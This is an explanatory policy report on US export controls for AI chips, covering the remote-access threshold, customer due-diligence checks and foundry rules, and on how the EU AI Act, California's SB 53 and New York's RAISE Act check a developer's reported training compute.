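To calculate TPP, a maker multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the result is the same.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can give Chinese companies the use of up to 757 H100s without a licence before it exceeds the threshold of 12,000,000. For Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, the limit is 333 chips. If the 10,000 accelerators in Johor were H100s, the operator could rent out 7.6% of them to Chinese companies without a licence. At 40% of peak speed, 757 H100s would take a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so the limit allows a good deal of commercial work but makes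 a frontier training run very slow.

TPP measures capacity, so a rented chip counts in full even when idle. This makes the threshold fairly easy to check. An officer needs the chip model, the number of chips and the rental contract, but not the usage logs that counting operations would require.

Deciding which chips to add together is difficult. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A Chinese company could therefore rent 750 H100s from each of four unlinked sites, staying just under the threshold at each one while having 3,000 chips in total. BIS has some reason to allow this, since a single large training run needs fast connections between its chips. But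 the company could use the four clusters for separate experiments or to serve a finished model to the public.

The two law firms' summaries also leave unclear whether each customer's computing power is counted separately. Wiley Rein refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", and Morrison Foerster to "companies". Suppose a site rents 200 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese firms. No customer is near the threshold, but together the five have 1,000 chips and exceed it. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for companies to raise before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

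### What an exporter has to know

Under US export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards or wilfully avoids the facts, so an exporter can't protect itself by never asking who a data centre's customers are.

The knowledge test can be met with weaker evidence than a test of fact would require. An exporter that asked sensible questions, received false answers and had no reason to doubt them has probably complied, even if a Chinese company ends up using the whole cluster. The exporter's file is good evidence that it made an effort, but it is reliable evidence of who uses the chips only if the answers in it are reliable.

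The exporter's knowledge also dates from the sale, and a data centre can change its customers a month later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore requires a licence for later changes of use too, and the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must obtain it. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the party holding the chips had no part in the original sale. An operator that bought H100s second-hand in 2025 would need a licence before giving a Chinese customer access to 800 of them. But BIS may not find out, because the chips stay in the same building and would still pass a location check.

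Foreign-made goods are normally exempt from US export rules if controlled American content makes up only a small share of their value. The new control also removes this exemption for goods containing the chips, so a foreign-made server built with them is still subject to the rules.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) gives the last day as 17 February 2027. Applying tells BIS who an operator's largest Chinese customers are, but an operator that doesn't apply runs the risk that BIS will learn of them anyway. Operators may also feel badly treated. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and companies can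 dispute them by citing BIS's own advice from 2009 and 2014.

### Evidence of headquarters and ownership

Under the rule, data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. BIS specifies that this includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the embargoed countries. The licence requirement itself is narrower and depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

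If a Singapore start-up has a 30% Chinese shareholder, the exporter's checks ought to find the shareholder, but a minority stake does not by itself make the start-up's ultimate parent Chinese. If that investor also appoints most of the board, the exporter has to decide whether the shareholder is the parent. A company's headquarters can be just as hard to place if the company is registered in the Cayman Islands, its directors live in Singapore and its engineers work in Beijing. BIS's summary of the rule names no document or ownership percentage that would settle such cases.

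A careful exporter would probably collect an extract from the company register, a list of directors and a chart of owners up to the individuals at the top, identify the source of the payments, and check all the names against US blacklists. The register is weak evidence of who controls the company, since in many countries owners supply the information themselves and the registrar checks little of it. The chart of owners normally comes from the customer, who has the strongest reason to leave somebody out.

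The rule has an exemption based on workload instead of ownership. BIS requires no licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. But recommender systems can run on the same GPUs as language models. If a Chinese customer with a video app said that the 2,000 H100s it rents only rank videos, the operator could accept that, and the rental contract wouldn't reveal a false statement. A hardware attestation would help only if someone could also inspect the source code.

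### What know-your-customer checks catch and miss

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where they are meant to stop criminals from opening accounts under false names. They work well when customers use their real names. For example, an exporter who looked up the parent of Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary would find a company headquartered in China, which is all the new rule requires for this part of the test.

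The checks also help against careless front companies, because a large cluster is more conspicuous than a single smuggled server. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 758 of them cost about $13 million a year. A company formed three months ago with no products or revenue would have to explain where that money comes from.

A well-prepared shell company is much harder to detect. Its owners can give it a real office, local directors and a plausible business, and let it trade for a year before it orders any chips. The Indian pharmaceutical company in the Russian case was a plausible buyer of this kind. With such a buyer, every document in the exporter's file might be genuine, and the only false statement would be about who will use the chips.

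Resale can hide the final user from the exporter even if nobody at the start of the chain lies. For example, an exporter might sell chips to an operator in Johor, which leases servers to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents them to a software firm in Dubai, which sells access to a user in Shenzhen. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so the user in Shenzhen counts. But the exporter may see only the operator's name, and each company in the chain has commercial reasons to keep its customer list private.

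An operator can forbid customers to resell, demand the right to audit them, and monitor where they log in from. The resale ban gives the operator grounds to cancel a contract once it discovers a breach. By checking login addresses, it can detect only users who don't use a VPN. In effect, BIS relies on sellers to verify their own customers, and a seller that investigates too closely may lose the sale. The threat of prosecution and of losing future chip supplies is meant to outweigh the incentive to avoid checking.

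### When nobody knows yet what the chip is

The data-centre control relies on the chip being a known product with a published speed. A company that can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips could design its own and pay a factory in Taiwan or South Korea to make them. The factory receives design files and a description of the chip's purpose, and there may be no product on the market to compare them with.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reversed the burden of proof with its foundry due diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS presumes that any logic chip (the kind that does calculations) made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is a controlled chip designed or marketed for data centres. The chip needs a licence unless a party that BIS accepts shows otherwise.

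A designer's word alone is not enough, because although the designer knows the chip best, it also has the most to gain from describing an AI accelerator as a processor for cameras. The factory and the packager (the company that mounts finished pieces of silicon, called dies, in a protective case and connects them) can instead check the chip's transistor count. Transistors are tiny switches, and their number limits how much arithmetic a chip can do at once. A factory can estimate the count from the size of the die and how densely its process packs transistors, without relying on the designer.

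The basic limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished chip, according to the South Korean journalist 이 (2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI accelerators use, the January 2025 rule raises the limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. An H100 has about 80 billion. The limit has to apply to the finished chip because a designer could otherwise order four 20-billion-transistor dies, each under the limit, and have them joined into one chip with as many transistors as an H100.

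| Whose word counts | What overcomes the presumption | If the designer is in, or owned from, a listed country (since November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised designer | BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the criteria for temporary authorised status | Accepted |
| Chip factory | The factory confirms that the finished chip is below the transistor limit | No longer accepted |
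| Approved packager | A packager on BIS's list confirms the same | No longer accepted |

Approved designers are the only designers whose word the rules accept, because US officials have already examined them. A designer applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and a government committee decides. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved the deadline for applications from April to 31 December 2026. Applicants may then count as authorised for another 180 days, until about the end of June 2027. BIS wanted more time to process the applications, and expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers.

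Smaller designers without that status mostly relied on the factory or the packager. BIS has approved 24 packagers, six of them South Korean, including Samsung Electronics. The November rule closes both routes to any designer that is located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, a country on one of three US lists of concern, which include China and Russia. It also closes them to designers with the same ties to five countries it singles out as diversion risks, including Malaysia and Singapore.

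According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in South-East Asia that divide an AI chip into parts below the transistor limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese factories. A packager can count the transistors in the chips it packages, but it can't easily find out what the customer will connect them to or who owns the customer. BIS therefore no longer accepts a physical measurement for these designers and asks about their identity instead. This catches the disguised company if the government's examination is better than the factory's. But an honest Singapore start-up whose camera chip has 5 billion transistors also needs approved or authorised status, or a licence, even though the chip is clearly far too small to be an H100.

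### Laboratory tests for chips sold to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepts different evidence of a chip's power when the chip is exported openly to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. A chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, but more and faster memory. The B200 is well over the limit.

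The exporter must certify that American customers won't have to wait longer for their orders and that production for China won't take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. It must also certify that shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States, so a company that had supplied 100,000 H200s at home could send at most 50,000. The exporter must certify, too, that the Chinese recipient has rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised users out. The applicant must also list remote users that are in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.

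BIS accepts the exporter's own word for most of this, although it says it will routinely check relevant parts. But an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' technical capabilities before any shipment leaves the country. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, must not be controlled by China or any other embargoed country, and must have no financial interest in any party to the sale.

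The laboratory can test a representative sample, but it must choose the sample itself so that the exporter can't hand over a few specially prepared chips. If one chip in ten were a faster model, a random sample of 30 would include at least one about 96% of the time. The test is strong evidence for a claim about a chip's power because it doesn't rely on the maker's specification or the buyer. It is less conclusive for a chip that the maker has slowed with software, since someone might later remove the restriction. BIS asks applicants to explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch, which should at least draw attention to such a chip.

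BIS depends on the applicant's list of remote users and the recipient's KYC procedures to determine who will use the chips in China, because no US laboratory can test that. A US official will find it much harder to check either one in Shanghai than in Singapore.

The January conditions appear to remain in force, since none of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule withdraws them. Exports to China still need a licence. If an application meets the conditions, BIS considers it on its merits but can refuse it. This easier policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary may therefore have a better chance of getting permission to rent a large cluster than to buy one, because BIS reviews such rentals case by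 case.

### The case for the rule and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that companies should not be able to avoid shipment restrictions by using data centres in third countries. (BIS now writes "super intelligence" where others write AI, following an executive order.) In its explanation of the rule, BIS adds that remote users could train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. If those are the dangers, it matters little whether the chips are in Shenzhen or Johor, and controlling shipments alone leaves an obvious way round the restrictions.

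Supporters can also point out that the rule is narrower than the one it replaces. Gayed, writing for investors in a newsletter that favours deregulation, welcomes the end of the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on computing power in more than 120 countries. The new data-centre control does not affect most customers and focuses on those with a headquarters or parent company in an embargoed country.

The objections mostly concern who must do the checking and how they can know when they have checked enough. Morrison Foerster tells operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might treat those sites as linked, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. These decisions are expensive, and BIS may still revise the terms they depend on. An operator that can't tell whether a customer's minority shareholder counts as a parent may turn away anyone with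 a Chinese investor and lose business that the rule allows.

South Korean chip companies worry that they may lose orders from small chip designers in the listed countries. Samsung's factories and the approved packagers could previously clear these designers' chips themselves and ship them quickly, but now they have to wait for a US decision.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether more licensing will reduce diversion as much as better enforcement of the existing rules would, and asks how anyone will measure success. Success is hard to measure for remote access. A smuggled chip found in Shenzhen is itself evidence, but a Chinese company that rents access through three intermediaries may leave no evidence outside their own records. A fall in known cases could therefore mean either that the rule is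 working or that the shell companies have become better at hiding the rentals.

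## What do AI laws accept as proof of training compute?

US export controls are based on how much computing a customer could do. AI safety laws instead impose extra duties on a developer if the number of operations it performed to train a single model exceeds a threshold. Nobody can determine that number from the finished model, so regulators start with the developer's own account.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives several reasons for using compute anyway. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A developer can estimate the amount of compute before training, but can test the model's abilities only afterwards. Cloud companies could help check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a threshold mostly affects developers with a lot of money.

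But the link between compute and capability has weakened as developers get more from synthetic data and from letting models reason longer in use. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using thresholds mainly to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The EU's threshold is becoming too low for that. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

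### What each law asks the developer to submit

Under *Article 51*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission must amend this threshold when technology makes that necessary. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
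|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Does the developer submit a compute figure? | Yes | No | Not on the statutory list, but the state can add it |
| Who enforces | The Commission, through its AI Office | The Attorney General | The Attorney General and a new state office |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

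Only the EU asks for evidence of a model's total training compute. *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and to include the information needed to demonstrate this. The first evidence may therefore be a forecast. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the Commission when they commit their chips to the run, which is usually no more than two weeks before training starts. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a developer's technical documentation to include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the computing resources used, the training time and the energy consumed.

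The AI Office can demand this documentation and other information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and *Article 101* sets the maximum fine. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

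The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission, when it evaluates a model, to ask for the source code, the weights (the model's trained parameters), the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. An expert with the weights could count the parameters in minutes, but the weights don't record how much data the developer used for training, which the Commission also needs to know.

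Under SB 53, as recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. None of these documents has to state the training compute. A developer that publishes them in effect concedes that its model is over the threshold, but if a developer publishes nothing, there is no document to check.

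The California Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to publish required documents, but SB 53 gives no agency a specific power to inspect training records. The law's special whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they might not cover an engineer who runs the cluster and knows the true compute total.

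New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will make the detailed rules. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement that lists the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. The statement must also contain whatever else the office requires, so the office could ask for a compute figure without a new law. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for leaving false information uncorrected, which is small compared with the tens of millions of dollars that a large training run can cost in chip rental alone.

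### Two ways to estimate the total

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two methods for estimating training compute. A developer may use either of these or its own method, as long as the estimate is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to make the estimate before training ends. The developer must also document its assumptions.

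The architecture-based method counts operations from the model's design. For many large language models the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs

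6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The hardware-based method is the same multiplication that a cloud provider can use to work out a customer's compute:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed the developer achieved. Suppose that the same developer used 16,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation, for 65 days, or 5.6 million seconds:

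16,000 × (5.6 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This model is well over the EU's threshold but below those of California and New York. The same cluster would take 18 days to reach 10^25 and about six months to reach 10^26.

The 30% margin doesn't affect this model's status, because even a true total of 2.5 × 10^25 would be over the EU's threshold. But if a developer reports 8 × 10^24, just below the threshold, the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25. An estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 therefore doesn't establish that a model is under the threshold, even if the developer is honest.

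Utilisation is the least certain input. The Commission assumes 50% in both of its worked examples of the hardware method instead of using a measurement. Using the wrong peak speed can also distort the estimate. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers, so a regulator who used an H100's 8-bit speed for a model trained with 16-bit numbers would get double the true figure. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which adjusts for bit length, so officials have to convert figures when moving between the US and EU systems.

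### What a mismatch tells the regulator

Erben and colleagues recommend asking for both estimates and comparing them. They find that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, while a more than tenfold gap would be evidence that the developer had broken the rules.

Recomputation is one innocent reason why a count of the chips' operations can exceed the figure a developer reports. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which can add about two operations per parameter per token. For a model with P parameters trained on D tokens, the chips then perform 8 × P × D operations instead of 6 × P × D, a third more. The Commission lets developers leave this extra work out of the reported figure.

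A dishonest developer could understate its compute and still keep the two estimates well within a factor of ten of each other. Suppose the developer in the example claimed to have used only 4 trillion tokens. The architecture method would then give 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold, while the hardware records still gave 3.6 × 10^25. That 3.75-fold gap is large enough to investigate but doesn't count as proof by Erben and colleagues' standard. The developer could explain it by saying its chips ran at 11% of peak speed instead of 40%. The regulator should then ask for the small-scale tests that developers run before a large training run, because these show what utilisation the developer expected.

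Energy use could provide a third estimate. At 700 watts each, 16,000 chips running for 65 days would consume about 17 gigawatt-hours, before cooling and other equipment. A metered electricity bill would be good evidence because the power company produces it. But Annex XI lets a developer that doesn't know its energy use calculate it from the computing resources used. A figure calculated that way depends on the developer's compute claim, so it can't confirm that claim.

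### What agreement leaves open

A developer that understands the formulas can report false figures that make the two estimates agree. If it claimed 4 trillion tokens and 17.4 days of training, both methods would give 9.6 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing estimates can't reliably detect fraud, since the developer supplies the inputs to both.

The methods can also give matching results for one training run while the developer leaves out others. The EU's threshold applies to the cumulative total, including later fine-tuning and most of the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission wants it to count the compute for all 100. The total excludes model evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned from.

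These rules can decide whether a model is over the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a 400-billion-parameter model on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.9 × 10^24 operations. The model then generates 5 trillion tokens of text, at two operations per parameter per token, which takes another 4 × 10^24. Training on the best tenth of that text adds 1.2 × 10^24. The total of 1.3 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but a regulator who checked only the original run would find two matching estimates below it. The developer could also get under the threshold lawfully by publishing all the synthetic text, because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data. It would then report 9.1 × 10^24.

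SB 53 and the RAISE Act count compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Neither mentions synthetic data, so a model's compute total may be smaller under SB 53 than under EU rules, which include the compute used to generate that data.

### Evidence from outside the developer

A regulator can check a compute claim with the cloud company that rented out the chips. Cloud companies already keep records for billing and performance monitoring, and Erben and colleagues consider this check technically feasible. In the example, the true run used 25 million chip-hours, but a claim of 17.4 days implies only 6.7 million, so an ordinary invoice would show that the claim is false.

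Cloud records set only an upper limit on training compute, because the customer may have used some of the chips to serve a finished model. A developer can also divide its work among several clouds. The records are much less useful as a check when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, and there is no outside record when a developer owns its data centre. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where EU law is hard to enforce. They suggest that developers could voluntarily obtain their cloud records and submit them as proof.

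A regulator could keep a map of large clusters to help find undeclared training runs. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The 16,000 chips in the example have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, so their owner would not have had to report them, even though they can pass the EU's threshold in less than three weeks.

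Regulators can also estimate training compute from a model's performance, which tends to improve predictably with compute. This needs no data from the developer, and Erben and colleagues suggest it for spot checks on models that supposedly fall far below the threshold. But it is a weak basis for a fine, because a model that learned from a larger parent model may perform much better than its own compute would predict, and the Commission's rules allow its developer to leave out the parent's compute.

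Testimony from an employee who knows about an undeclared training run may be better evidence than any of these estimates. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of its rules, and that protection isn't limited to staff who work on safety incidents.

### Signed training records and partial re-running

Yonadav Shavit proposed a more demanding system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally log a hash of the model weights they held in memory. The developer would keep a record of the run, including its data, settings and regular checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Inspectors would read the logs from a sample of chips and ask for a training record that explained each hash. They could re-run parts of the recorded training to check whether the stated data and settings turned one checkpoint into the next. If the chip signed its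 log, as it signs a hardware attestation, the developer couldn't edit the log without the chip's key.

Re-running a small part of the 65-day run is affordable. If the run had 1,000 segments, repeating each one would take about 25,000 chip-hours, or $50,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Repeating ten would cost $500,000 and take 1,000 chips a little over ten days. The developer would also have to store the checkpoints. At 12 bytes per parameter, a common size for a checkpoint from which training can resume, 1,000 checkpoints would take up 4.8 petabytes.

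Which segments an inspector re-runs matters more than how many. To report less than 10^25 operations, the developer in the example could delete 723 consecutive segments and present the remaining 277 as the whole run. Only the join between the two surviving parts would be false, and an inspector who re-ran ten segments at random would have less than a 4% chance of testing it. But the weights would usually change far more across that join than between ordinary checkpoints, so an inspector who checked the largest changes first would probably find it. Small differences are harder to interpret, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. The inspector therefore has to allow some tolerance, which a dishonest developer may be able to exploit.

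Shavit's system also needs a register of chips, because a developer could train secretly on machines that inspectors don't know about. Erben and colleagues think the full system could detect both under-reported and undeclared training runs, but they stress that the necessary technology doesn't exist yet and that governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers would all have to take part.

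### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof of training would remove the need to trust the chip or repeat the work. The developer first commits to its data and starting weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then produces a mathematical proof that running the training procedure on that data leads to the final weights. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and a false proof is practically impossible to construct.

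Such a proof takes a long time to produce. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues reported in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) that their system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. The model in the example is 40,000 times larger. If its training took a million steps, proving them one after another would take more than 28 years even at the small network's speed. Faster methods and parallel computing can reduce that time, but they would have to improve on Kaizen enormously before a developer could prove a run near either legal threshold.

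A proof would also cover only the run that the developer chose to prove. It would show that the final weights came from the committed data in a stated number of steps, which rules out hidden training between the start and the finish, but not whether another model generated some of that data or how much compute that took.

None of the three laws requires developers to provide signed training records or cryptographic proofs, or requires regulators to accept them. An EU developer could submit them to support its estimate, because the Commission lets developers choose the method. However, the AI Act text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* allows the Commission to specify how developers must measure compute and energy, so that their documentation is "comparable and verifiable".

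California also has an opportunity to revise its rules. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers. The law's other test is revenue, which outsiders can check in a publicly traded company's audited accounts, but privately held developers need not publish theirs. SB 53 doesn't require either kind of company to publish a comparable document for training compute.

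## When is a government's word accepted?

An export agency can't enter a data centre in another country without permission, but the host state can enter it, demand a list of tenants, seize servers and prosecute a director who lied. Exporting states therefore ask foreign governments to vouch for sites, buyers and shipments. They seldom accept these assurances on their own. An assurance's value depends on what the government could have found out and what it would lose by being wrong.

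### What governments sign

In the arms trade, the buyer's government often signs the end-user certificate, which states who will use the goods and for what. For computing hardware, the buyer usually signs it, and a ministry may add its own confirmation. US rules require a statement from China's commerce ministry for many licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000. The United States collects this formal assurance even from the state it suspects most, but still decides on the licence itself.

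An import certificate is a document in which an authority in the importing country confirms that the buyer has promised to import the goods and not to re-export them without permission. Western states used these certificates widely during the Cold War, often with a second document that customs officers issued when the goods arrived. For the 10,000 accelerators in Johor, the two documents together would be good evidence that the chips reached Malaysia, but no evidence that they were still there three months later.

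A re-export permit, like the one Malaysia requires for high-performance US chips, covers chips leaving the country. But smugglers don't apply for permits, so an empty permit file could mean either that no chips have left or that some left illegally.

BIS created its Data Center Validated End User programme in 2024 to approve foreign data centres in advance, so that they could receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The operator applies and accepts conditions, including visits by US officials. The US government can also seek assurances from the host government about how the site will protect the technology. These assurances support the operator's application, but BIS can still inspect the site.

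Bilateral agreements cover more than one site. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States it would align its national-security rules more closely with American ones and protect US technology from diversion. That November, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The agreement made Washington more willing to grant licences, but they are still required, so Washington can withhold the next batch if it is unhappy with the last.

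| Form | Who signs | What they promise | What the exporting state can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-user certificate | The buyer, sometimes with a ministry | A named user and use | The buyer's existence; the site, if the host allows a visit | Prosecution or blacklisting of the buyer |
| Import certificate | The importing state's authority | The goods will enter and not leave without permission | Customs proof of arrival | Penalties under the importing state's law |
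| Re-export permit | The host state's trade ministry | It has authorised a particular departure | The permit against shipping records | Penalties under the host state's law |
| Validated data centre | The operator; the host state may add assurances | Security, reporting and no diversion | Reports and site visits | BIS withdraws the approval |
| Bilateral agreement | Both governments | Aligned rules and protection against diversion | Company reports; whatever access the agreement gives | Refusal of later licences; diplomatic pressure |

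### What Malaysia can police and what it can't see

Malaysia's response to the Megaspeed blacklisting shows why a host state's help is valuable. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia ordered the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven blacklisted firms. A signature or ping could not have imposed this ban. Malaysia can also enforce it at the building, whereas BIS can punish a landlord in Johor by cutting off its supply of chips.

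The order applies only to companies that somebody has already named. If the people behind a blacklisted firm form a new company, an operator could sign a lease with it in good faith. To find that company, the ministry would need to know who has the chips, and it doesn't. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked parliament how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He had asked the United States for a list of importers. The News International reports that Malaysia would use the list to track shipments in a public registry.

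This admission greatly weakens an earlier assurance. In November Johari said that Malaysia had received no evidence of data-centre tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He wanted to see the shipping manifests before acting and said, "We cannot simply accuse." That standard is proper for a prosecution, but a ministry without a list of importers could easily fail to notice that chips had gone, so its lack of evidence is little reason to believe they are still in Malaysia.

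Malaysia is partly responsible for the gap because it requires no permit to import AI chips. Customs declarations name an importer, but tariff codes group AI servers with ordinary computers, so officials would have to pick out the relevant shipments from a very large number. Washington may not have a complete list to give, either. Before 19 November most buyers in Malaysia needed no US licence, so BIS has no licence files on many of the chips already there. Nvidia and the server makers have sales records, but these may cover only the first buyer. US law generally keeps licence information confidential, although the government can release it when it decides that doing so serves the national interest.

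AsiaOne puts data-centre investment in Malaysia at nearly US$100 billion since 2021, which gives the government a reason not to scrutinise tenants too closely. But the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect semiconductor trade with the United States worth RM233 billion. A foreign agency can therefore expect Malaysia to act on a well-documented case that threatens this trade, but has less reason to expect it to look for cases that nobody abroad has noticed.

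US officials would have more evidence than an assurance if they worked inside the host country. CSIS recommends posting export-control attachés with foreign governments, sharing data, and running joint investigations with customs authorities in diversion hubs, which it says include the Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong. An attaché could compare Nvidia's sales records with Malaysian customs files, which neither government can do alone. Malaysia has at least begun its own effort to check shipments. Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, report that customs and enforcement agencies will help with the review.

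### Five countries and an American exemption

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) currently gives little weight to host states' assurances, as the November 2026 rule shows. The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also covers transfers of advanced chips within those countries, where BIS describes the risk of diversion as "unacceptable". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

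The exemption for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent depends on reports, which, according to Morrison Foerster, must come from whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. For a new shipment, BIS therefore gets its report from the seller, which knows what it delivered to Johor but may not know where the chips are a year later.

Suppose two companies each run 10,000 H100s in neighbouring buildings in Johor. The first has its headquarters in Texas and uses no location software. The second is Japanese, and its chips answer a landmark server in Singapore within 5 ms every hour, which rules out their being in China. Only the Japanese company needs a licence for its next shipment, although BIS has much better evidence of where that company's existing chips are.

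BIS has a reasonable argument for treating companies with US headquarters differently. American courts can fine a US parent company, imprison its executives or order it to hand over records, and a large cloud company would risk its whole business by letting a few thousand chips disappear. Sorting applicants by headquarters also takes a small agency almost no effort, which leaves more staff for the remaining cases. BIS would have to compare how often chips go missing from American-owned sites and from other sites in the same countries to know how well this filter works.

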